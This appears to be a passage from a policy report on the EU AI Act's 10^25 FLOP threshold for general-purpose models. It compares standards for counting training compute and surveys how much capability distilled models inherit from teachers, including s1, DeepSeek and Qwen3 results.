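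The notification must give the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describe the method, including any approximations. A provider that started from another company's weights would need that company's training compute, or an estimate of it, to calculate the total, although the Commission does not ask for a list of parent models.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission advises it to submit benchmark results or forecasts, along with details of the model's design, data and training. The provider cannot rely on safeguards to argue that the model is safe, because the Commission regards them as part of managing the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns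 of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

In these cases, "high-impact" means comparable to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of escaping the classification once leading developers train with many times that amount.

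### Duties above the threshold and designation below it

The Act sets no maximum for training compute, so a company may train and sell a model above 10^25 FLOP if it fulfils the duties listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties apply even if the provider releases the model openly. The Commission can enforce them by requiring a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market.

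Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold is meant to capture. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The criteria are in an annex to the Act, and Recital 111 gives examples, including the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The recital's examples do not include a model's lineage, but the Commission can judge the model's abilities without knowing it.

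Designation is the main safeguard against a student model that has learned much from a teacher whose training compute nobody counts. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised smaller models improve. The power to designate partly addresses this criticism, because a small but capable student can still come under the same duties as its teacher.

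Designation is slower than the threshold, however. When a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, the duties begin at once and the provider must notify the Commission. A designated model acquires its duties only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and until then the student may be on sale without them. The Commission also has to find the model first. As of the July 2025 guidelines, only compute could trigger a requirement to notify, because the Commission had not yet added benchmarks that would do so. A provider whose student stayed below the threshold therefore had no duty to report how capable it was.

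The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. It can ask again six months after any decision to keep the designation. A mistaken designation can therefore be corrected while the model remains on the market.

### The threshold and enforcement in 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, took effect that day. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no changes to Article 51. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified parts of a law itself, without another law like the Omnibus. The article's reasons for an adjustment include better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

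The dates of the guidelines are less clear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the text at that time as a draft to be formally adopted after translation. The Commission now offers it in all 24 official languages. Mayer Brown dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. These dates are not good evidence of a new counting rule, because the 10^23 FLOP criterion the firm describes was already in the 2025 text. The April date may refer to formal adoption.

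The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that had models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

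The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq mentions no questions about how providers counted their compute. If the AI Office finds the answers insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself.

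## Deciding which computation enters the count

Any regulator that sets a compute limit has to decide which computation belongs to a model, as the European Commission did. Three groups have published detailed guidance. All three count the operations that update the model's weights, but they disagree about most of the related work, such as generating data, training reward models and runs that were abandoned after going wrong. These disagreements can determine whether a model close to a cap is legal.

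### Three accounting standards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024) is the earliest of the three and reflects a consensus among several leading AI developers. The Forum treats several networks as one model only if the developer trained them together, at least in part. If a developer joins separately trained networks and then trains the result further, all their compute counts toward one total. If it runs a chatbot alongside a safety filter but never trains the two together, they count as separate models, each with its own compute total.

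The Forum does not count recomputation. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token without making the model more capable. The Forum also does not count discarded versions of a model, and it accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Developers would report only the best variant of each base model every six months. This reporting rule suits a reporting threshold but not a cap, which has to cover every variant.

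Erben and colleagues wrote the most detailed standard, in their study for the Joint Research Centre. It speaks only for its authors, and the editors warn against reading it as the Commission's position. It has three rules:

- **R1.** Computation counts if it directly contributes to updating the weights of the released model. In doubtful cases, the developer considers whether the computation updates the final weights, or whether it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If either is true, it counts.
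- **R2.** The developer estimates the total from its chips and again from the model's parameters, and the regulator uses the average.
- **R3.** Items that together make up less than 20% of the total need no detailed tracking, unless the regulator asks for them.

Casper and colleagues offer seven principles for counting compute. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a model, except for open resources and work that only reduces risk. They would also require developers to report their compute item by item.

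| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | Left out if the data could train other models | Counted if the developer pays for it |
| Reward and preference models | Not addressed | Running them counts if the result depends on the model's current state; training them usually doesn't | Counted if the developer pays for it |
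| Discarded runs | Left out | Left out | Counted, if "everything" is read literally |
| Safety training | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if it only reduces risk |
| Open models and datasets | Not addressed | Data left out; training behind inherited weights counts | Exempt |

### Averages and allowances close to a cap

Erben and colleagues define the average in R2 inconsistently. The main text uses the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product, while the annex uses the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. The choice rarely matters, because with the typical gap of 1.4 times, the two averages are 1.18 and 1.17 times the lower estimate. But if a developer's estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24. Under a cap of 10^25, the model would be illegal by the main text's definition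 and legal by the annex's.

Averaging also assumes that both methods measure the same thing. Chip records normally capture everything that ran on the chips, including exempt work, while the parameter formula covers only the stages the developer enters into it. For this reason, Erben and colleagues describe the chip-based figure as a natural ceiling. The average of a ceiling and a narrower count is hard to interpret. A regulator enforcing a cap could instead use the higher figure and require the developer to justify any deductions.

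The 20% allowance in R3 comes from measurement error. After averaging, the two methods still differed by about 18%, which Erben and colleagues rounded up. But measurement errors can raise or lower the total, while omissions always lower it. If untracked items stay out of the total, as the rule seems to allow, a developer could report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was close to 1.24 × 10^25. The Forum's 5% margin would limit the true figure to about 1.04 × 10^25.

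The Forum's standard counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Erben and colleagues generally agree but make an exception for BitNet, a design that stores weights in a single bit and replaces multiplications with simpler operations. They suggest that the 6 in the standard formula could fall to 0.16, because the energy used for a multiplication and an addition drops from 7.66 to 0.20 picojoules. But this 38-fold energy saving doesn't show that the hardware performs 38 times fewer operations. With the lower coefficient, a developer could report a run of 10^26 FLOP as 2.6 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting the operations the hardware performs, which is a safer rule for a cap.

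### Self-play and preference tuning

Erben and colleagues test R1 on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations to find a better move than its network would have chosen unaided. It then trained the network to predict the improved choice. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training about 10^11, so a count that included only the training would record less than 0.2% of the compute.

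R1 includes the search because the search depends on the model's current state. The positions were useful for training because they matched what the network could do at that moment, and Erben and colleagues argue that they would be much less useful for training a different network.

Their other case is the preference tuning of Tülu 405B. AllenAI gathered prompts and had both Tülu and outside models answer them. Another capable model graded the answers, and AllenAI paired better answers with worse ones. A frozen copy of Tülu, called the reference model, then calculated how likely it was to give each answer. During training, Tülu learned to favour the better answers, using the reference model's figures as a baseline.

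For Tülu's preference tuning, Erben and colleagues count only the training and the reference model's calculations, which have no use beyond training Tülu. They exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades, because those could help train other models. The counted compute comes to the 5 × 10^20 FLOP given earlier, against about 4 × 10^25 for Tülu's parent. In practice, AllenAI would not have to track any of this under R3, because the amounts are so small. Erben and colleagues note that tuning with so little compute can still improve particular abilities considerably, and they would let the regulator demand the compute figures if those abilities were dangerous.

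The two cases show how easily a developer could get around R1. AlphaGo Zero and Tülu both learned partly from their own outputs, but the compute for generating those outputs counts only for AlphaGo Zero. AllenAI generated Tülu's answers in advance from a frozen checkpoint and saved them, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept producing new games as it improved. A developer could make AlphaGo Zero's process resemble Tülu's by repeatedly pausing training, generating a large batch of games, saving it as a dataset and training on it. Each batch would then look like reusable data, which could remove almost all of the counted compute for a system like AlphaGo Zero.

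A legislator could prevent this by counting the compute used to generate everything that any version of a model produces for its own training. The European Commission comes close by counting the generation of all unpublished synthetic data, but a developer could still avoid the count by publishing each batch.

### Synthetic data

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data and to train the model that generated it. They compare synthetic data to text written by people, which takes no compute to produce and can be used to train any number of models. They also consider the generation compute hard to establish. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers had not disclosed their compute. And a company that makes its own data shouldn't have a higher total than one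 that buys the same data.

They also object that the compute used to produce a training example varies with how many answers the developer rejects. One company might generate 10 answers and keep the best, while another generates 100 and keeps one. This variation makes it difficult to say how much capability each FLOP adds. It is less of an obstacle to counting, since a developer running its own generator can record every token, including the rejected ones.

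The main argument for counting synthetic data is that generating it can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, but it exceeds the 20% allowance in R3, and a developer that could exclude data generation from the count would have an incentive to shift more of its compute there. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendation is in tension with Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

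Rules can prevent developers from avoiding the count by buying synthetic data instead of generating it. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate the data if the data is unpublished, apparently regardless of who generated it. The buyer then needs the compute figure from the supplier, which may refuse to disclose the size of its model. For such cases, a law could set a default number of FLOP per token, high enough to encourage suppliers to provide the real figure.

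Some ways of using models to prepare data don't fit the usual idea of synthetic text. Epoch AI reports that the developers of Kimi K2 used models to build practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to judge the quality of existing text and discard the worst. If a model reads a trillion tokens written by people and selects half of them, it has generated almost no training data, but its compute may have improved the result considerably. A rule that counts only the compute used to generate data would miss this, while Casper and colleagues' principle of counting all the developer's compute would include it.

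### Reward and preference models

A reward model uses computation both when the developer trains it and when it scores answers during reinforcement learning. The European Commission leaves out the training but doesn't explicitly address the scoring. Erben and colleagues would count the scoring when it produces training signals specific to the current model, which it does in reinforcement learning. They would also count the reward model's training if it and the current model develop together and each depends on the other. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to detect them.

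This reasoning conflicts with the Commission's position on value functions. A value function predicts how well an unfinished answer will eventually score, and developers often train it alongside the main model. The two then depend on each other much as the networks in the example do, so R1 seems to include the value function's training. The Commission, however, lists value functions among the auxiliary models whose training doesn't count.

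One can estimate the amount of scoring from the design of the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example with 512 prompts per batch, 8 answers per prompt and 100,000 batches, or about 4.1 × 10^8 answers to score. If each answer has 1,000 tokens and the reward model has 7 billion parameters, the scoring takes 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 × 4.1 × 10^8, or about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP. For a main model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 1.4% of the compute for generating the answers and training on them. A reward model as large as the main model would add 20%.

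Leaving reward-model training out of the count is harmless when reward models are small, but it gives developers a reason to make them larger. According to Epoch AI, the quality of the feedback determines how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A company near a compute cap could use a lot of compute to train a verifier and keep the main model's training short.

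However, one reward model can serve many main models. If its full training compute counts towards each of them, the developer's totals add up to more compute than it used. That is acceptable if the purpose is to estimate each model's capability, but it penalises a developer for reusing a tool. The reward model then also resembles a teacher model in distillation, whose training compute raises the same question on a much larger scale.

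### Failed and discarded runs

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches because their information isn't explicitly included in the final model. Erben and colleagues also leave them out, arguing that experiments contribute to the field's general knowledge, as earlier research does, and that nobody counts the compute behind published research toward every model that benefits from it.

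This is convincing for a run that crashes or a small test that answers a scientific question. It is weaker for a search, in which the developer trains many candidates to find the best one. Suppose a company tries 50 mixtures of training data, using 1% of the final run's compute for each. The experiments take half as much compute as the final run, and the choice of mixture may improve the model more than extra training would have. Neither the Forum nor Erben and colleagues would count these experiments. MIRI's draft treaty includes large searches over training settings in its definition of a training run.

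Casper and colleagues' principle of counting all the compute a developer uses would cover the 50 experiments, but they would be hard to assign to a particular model. If the results guide three later models, the developer could add the full amount to each, divide it by three, or assign it all to the first. Only adding the full amount to each would prevent a company from lowering a model's count by announcing more models. But then a company with a long research history could never train a model below a low cap, while a new company that copied its published methods could.

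A cap could exclude earlier research but count the candidate models that the developer trained for the same release and compared before choosing one. Most of these candidates would appear in the developer's test records. Aguirre's rule for discarded models seems to depend on whether an engineer or a program made the choice, but this rule would apply in either case. A crashed run wouldn't count unless the developer reused its weights, its data or a model trained on its outputs.

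### Safety training

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risk. If safety training counts, a developer just below a cap has to choose between using its remaining compute to make its model safer and using it to make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because, they argue, safety techniques often improve capabilities too, and the two effects are hard to separate. Training on human preferences, for example, can teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. Under a broad exemption, a developer could leave much of its post-training out of the count by describing it as safety work.

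Whether training qualifies depends largely on the word "only". Teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons might qualify, but preference tuning that also raises its test scores would not. The developer would have to test the model before and after the training to show that it had not become more capable. This is easiest when safety training is a separate stage, but many developers mix safety examples with others in the same run.

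The exemption may also matter less than either side suggests. Erben and colleagues estimate that the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. Even if all of that had been safety training, counting it would hardly have changed the total. Reinforcement learning can use much more compute. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, but most of that went into improving its reasoning. A developer could normally offset the compute used for safety training by shortening pre-training slightly.

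Much safety work already falls outside the count without a special exemption. Under the Forum's rule, a separately trained safety filter counts as a different model. The European Commission also leaves out evaluations and red-teaming. A cap could exempt the same activities and count all training that changes the model's weights, whatever its purpose. If a regulator still worried about discouraging safety training, it could exempt documented safety stages up to a small fixed share, such as 1% of the total.

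### Open models and datasets

One reason to exempt open resources is that the count should reflect what a developer spent. A developer who uses a dataset that someone else published did not pay to make it, may not know how it was made, and gains no advantage over competitors who can also download it. An exemption also lets universities and small companies use public datasets without tracing how they were made.

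The exemption's weakness is that a model's abilities don't depend on who paid for them. If the exemption covered open weights, Tülu's total would include only AllenAI's own training, much as it does under last-run counting. That total would describe AllenAI's spending reasonably well but would be a poor guide to what the model can do. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data but not public weights. This distinction is practical because developers generally know which weights they started from, even when they can't trace their data.

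An exemption for all open resources would also let a company leave its own earlier training out of the count. It could train a model just below the cap, publish the weights, and start a second run from them with the count reset to zero. A subsidiary or partner could publish the weights instead. To prevent this, a law could limit the exemption to resources that independent parties published before the project began. For a cap on dangerous capabilities, it would be safer to apply this limited exemption only to data and to count the compute used to train any starting weights, regardless of who released them.

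### Computation after release

Training compute is a poor indicator of how much computation a model uses when answering. A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer, generating many attempts and choosing the best, or searching through possible solutions. Tools also improve performance, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to programming tools and databases, which makes it a much stronger programmer without further training.

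Erben and colleagues exclude the computation a model uses to answer queries because it takes place after the developer has finished the model. Recital 111 similarly sets the cutoff at deployment. The disadvantage is that a smaller model that uses a lot of computation to answer may match a larger one that exceeds the cap.

Adding this computation to the training total would cause a different problem, because the total would grow as people used the model. If Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion tokens a day, it would use about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP daily and match its training compute in 47 days. Heavy use could therefore make a lawful model illegal even though its weights had not changed. A limit on the speed of computation, such as Aguirre's, avoids this.

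Computation that starts as ordinary use can become part of training. If a developer uses search or repeated attempts to produce training examples, Erben and colleagues would count that compute the same way as AlphaGo Zero's search. It is less clear whether to count the compute behind customer conversations. Suppose a company saves a billion answers its chatbot gave customers and trains the next version on them. Under R1, the answers are reusable data, and the compute that generated them is not counted. The Commission's guidelines cover unpublished synthetic data without mentioning why it was generated, so a literal reading includes the compute for all billion answers. The company would have used that compute anyway to serve its customers, but the new model benefits from it.

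### A template for an itemised account

An itemised account lets a regulator apply different counting rules to the same records. If a developer reports only a total, nobody else can tell whether that total includes rejected data or discarded runs. Even small research projects can produce an itemised account. *Phantom Gains* (2026) lists 48 runs by type of experiment, with the number of generated answers, tokens and cost for each. In its main experiments, one set of evaluations required 600,000 answers, while training took about 270 steps, and most of the cost came from generating answers.

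Exemptions make it harder to count compute from chip records. Erben and colleagues warn that these records can't distinguish between two processes running on the same chip, so a developer might have to run counted and exempt work on different machines. They recommend recording the chips used in each phase, their utilisation, the duration, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind each estimate.

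The template below uses the company from the EU example, which trained a 100-billion-parameter model and generated unpublished data with a 400-billion-parameter one. It adds an abandoned pre-training run, a 10-billion-parameter reward model, and evaluations. A quarter of the fine-tuning data consists of safety examples.

| Line | What to record | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Source, release date and earlier training compute | Started from random weights | 0 |
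| Pre-training | Active parameters and tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | Generator, all tokens including rejected ones, and whether the data is public | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tokens generated, with generation, reference scoring and updates shown separately | 10 × 100 billion × 1.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Reward model, scoring | Size and tokens scored | 2 × 10 billion × 1.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^22 |
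| Reward model, training | Size, tokens and other models that use it | 6 × 10 billion × 50 billion | 3 × 10^21 |
| General fine-tuning | Tokens and purpose | 6 × 100 billion × 15 billion | 9 × 10^21 |
| Safety fine-tuning | Tokens, with test results before and after | 6 × 100 billion × 5 billion | 3 × 10^21 |
| Discarded runs | Reason for stopping and anything reused | 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
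| Evaluations and red-teaming | Tokens generated, and whether any became training data | 2 × 100 billion × 100 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Recomputation | Repeated operations included in chip records | None | 0 |

Casper and colleagues' principles give this model about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, if they include the abandoned run. The Commission's rules give 1.04 × 10^25, and R1 gives 9.6 × 10^24 because it leaves out both the synthetic data and the abandoned run. Reinforcement learning, reward scoring and fine-tuning make up only 13% of the R1 count, so under R3 the company might report pre-training alone, at 8.4 × 10^24. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the model is illegal under the first two counts and legal under the other two.

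## How much capability a distilled model inherits, and at what cost

The company in the worked example counts the compute its 400-billion-parameter model used to write training text, but under most rules it can leave out the compute used to train that model. How much this omission matters depends on how much of a teacher's ability passes to its student. A thousand examples from a strong teacher can greatly improve a student's mathematics. In one experiment, this took about three millionths of the compute used to produce the student's starting weights. But students pick up ways of working more easily than knowledge, and a student that is weak before distillation remains weak afterward.

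### Three forms of distillation

In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. Both models read the same text. At each position, each model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training looks only at the probability the student gave to the token that actually came next. Distillation compares the two models across the whole vocabulary:

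distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a, where p_T(a) is the teacher's probability and p_S(a) is the student's. The temperature, τ, divides the logits before softmax, and a value above 1 gives unlikely tokens more influence. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's and leaves the teacher unchanged.

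Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "mug". Ordinary training teaches the student to expect "mug". A teacher that gives "cup" a 60% probability and "mug" 25% also teaches it that "cup" was more likely and that "flask" was possible. The student gets more information from each token, but the developer needs the teacher's logits, which usually means having its weights. Companies therefore use this method mostly within their own model families. According to Epoch AI, for example, Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth.

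Distillation through text needs only the teacher's answers, so it works with any model that the developer can query over the internet. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them (often with its reasoning written out), discards poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest with the ordinary training loss. The method's weakness is that the student is trained only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would never have made.

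On-policy distillation addresses this weakness by having the student write the attempts. The teacher reads each attempt and calculates a probability for every token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on each token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer. For each token, the student uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to write and 6 to train, and the teacher uses 2 per parameter to read. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each model accounts for half of the compute. If the teacher's token probabilities are not available, a developer can have the teacher mark whole answers and use the marks as rewards, but this gives the student less information.

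### When distillation saves compute

Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% as much training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although DistilBERT could not have been distilled without that training.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what happens when the teacher's compute does count. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, using the probability-matching loss. From these runs they fitted a formula that predicts a student's error to within about 1%. They compared distillation with ordinary training at equal total compute, which they calculated approximately as:

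total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from and D_T the number the teacher trained on. The terms cover the student's training, the teacher's calculations for the student and the teacher's own training. For the 8-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 405B, the last term is by far the largest. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact formula for the forward pass, because the factor of 2 is inaccurate for small models.)

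Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. If the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training on a modest compute budget. Ordinary training catches up with enough compute or data, and larger students need more before it does. If the developer has to train the teacher and distils only one student from it, ordinary training always gives a lower error for a model of the student's size.

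If a compute cap doesn't count the teacher, distillation looks more efficient than it is. Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a budget between teacher and student. For students above about 10 billion parameters and budgets above about 10^25 FLOP, equal shares should go to training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher, so last-run counting would record only about a third of the compute.

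These experiments measured prediction error on web text, and the student models started from random weights. Recent distillation mostly starts from a model that is already trained and targets a particular skill, and the relationship between compute and capability looks very different in that setting.

### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They narrowed these to 1,000 examples by removing questions that two Qwen models from Alibaba could already solve, favouring questions with long reasoning, and spreading the selection over 50 subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

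At 40% utilisation, the fine-tuning used about 16 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 1,560 seconds × 0.4, or 10^19 FLOP. At full speed, the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning therefore used about 1/350,000 of the compute used to train the starting weights, and a thousandth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. These figures exclude the compute used to train Gemini and to generate its 59,029 answers, of which the team kept fewer than one in fifty.

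DeepSeek had used the same method on a larger scale. It fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its reasoning model R1. If the average example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student took about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, still well under a thousandth of the compute in that student's weights. Muennighoff and colleagues give these scores in percent:

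| Model | Examples from the teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for s1 | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with its thinking time controlled | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1's 32-billion-parameter student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher of s1 | | 60.0 | | |
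| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of R1's student | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of competition problems. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50% means seven more correct answers. The third row uses the same weights as the second, but the team made the model reason for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait". This raised the score without further training.

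Learning from R1 improved a Qwen model more than direct reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 47% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on R1's examples.

Most of the benefit of distillation can come from the teacher's reasoning rather than the answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The untuned model scored 0.76%. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on worked reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models raised it to between 51.75% and 54.78%. The starting score suggests that the model produced hardly any usable answers, so part of the gain probably came from learning how to set out a solution. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored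 11.25% after training on answers alone, and the teachers' reasoning added between 1 and 5 points. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped less than training on the full text but still helped, so hiding a model's full reasoning makes distillation harder without preventing it.

### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in its Qwen3 technical report (2025). Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on text from larger Qwen3 models, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. Distillation also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. This suggests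 that the teacher helped the student solve some problems it could not work out on its own. The comparison used only mathematics and programming prompts, and the GPU hours exclude the teacher's training.

If the chips performed like H100s at 40% utilisation, the distillation took roughly 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP and the reinforcement learning roughly 2.6 × 10^22. Under MIRI's agreement, the reinforcement learning would need approval, while the distillation, which was more effective, would not even need to be reported.

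The teacher need not be a larger model. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) used earlier checkpoints of the student. Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at things it used to do well, so the method finds earlier versions that still do them better and trains the current model on only those things. On search tasks, it beat reinforcement learning alone by 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 percentage points for three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A simpler alternative used the same model as the teacher and gave it extra information about the task. It scored within about one percentage point of the untrained model, so the extra information did not make up for the lack of a teacher that was better at some things.

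### Style, capacity and general knowledge

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT gave a misleading impression of success. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. In targeted tests, however, the copies barely improved on their base models at tasks the training data covered poorly, including factual questions. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but not its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

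Later experiments had better conditions, with much stronger base models, teachers that wrote out their reasoning, and problems whose answers a developer could check. The 2023 result therefore no longer shows that distillation transfers only style, though it still shows why people's impressions of a distilled model, or its resemblance to the teacher, are poor evidence of what it can do.

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helps the student at first, but eventually makes it worse, because the student can no longer imitate the teacher's probabilities well enough to benefit. This problem, which they call the capacity gap, depends on how much each model can learn from data as well as on its size, so a small teacher trained on a great deal of text can also cause it. Developers can work around the gap by distilling a large model into a medium-sized one and then distilling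 that into a small one, which adds another model to the lineage.

Training a student model to act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, seems to change its general knowledge little. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) compared three small models' scores on four tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning before and after such training. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 66.2% to 66.5%, though its score on MMLU, which covers academic subjects from law to chemistry, fell from 72.7% to 71.3%.

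### Tests on agent tasks

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) describes the most detailed agent test, which used Gemini 3 Pro to teach smaller models to operate websites. Gemini first explored six sites, including a shop and an online forum, and invented 3,000 tasks with hints about what success would look like. It then attempted the tasks without seeing the hints, and a separate instance of Gemini used the hints to judge the attempts. The 2,322 successful attempts gave 16,353 steps, each with a page, Gemini's reasoning and its action.

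Training Qwen3.5-9B for two passes through these steps took at most about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, close to the figure for s1. This upper bound assumes that every step has the maximum length of 8,192 tokens. The last column of the table gives the share of the original gap between student and teacher that training closed. The other scores are success rates in percent.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
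|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52% |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 26% |
| WorkArena L1 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39% |
| WorkArena++ L2 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19% |
| MiniWoB | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 50% |

WebArena tests the student on the sites it trained on, but with new tasks written by people. WorkArena uses business software that appears nowhere in the training data, and the student still gained 18.2 points there. Skills such as filling in forms and reading tables evidently carry over to unfamiliar sites. Distillation transferred the least capability on WorkArena++, where tasks combine many steps. The student more than quadrupled its score but still succeeded on only one task in ten, compared with about four in ten for the teacher. This score matters most if the danger in an advanced model lies in long, independent work.

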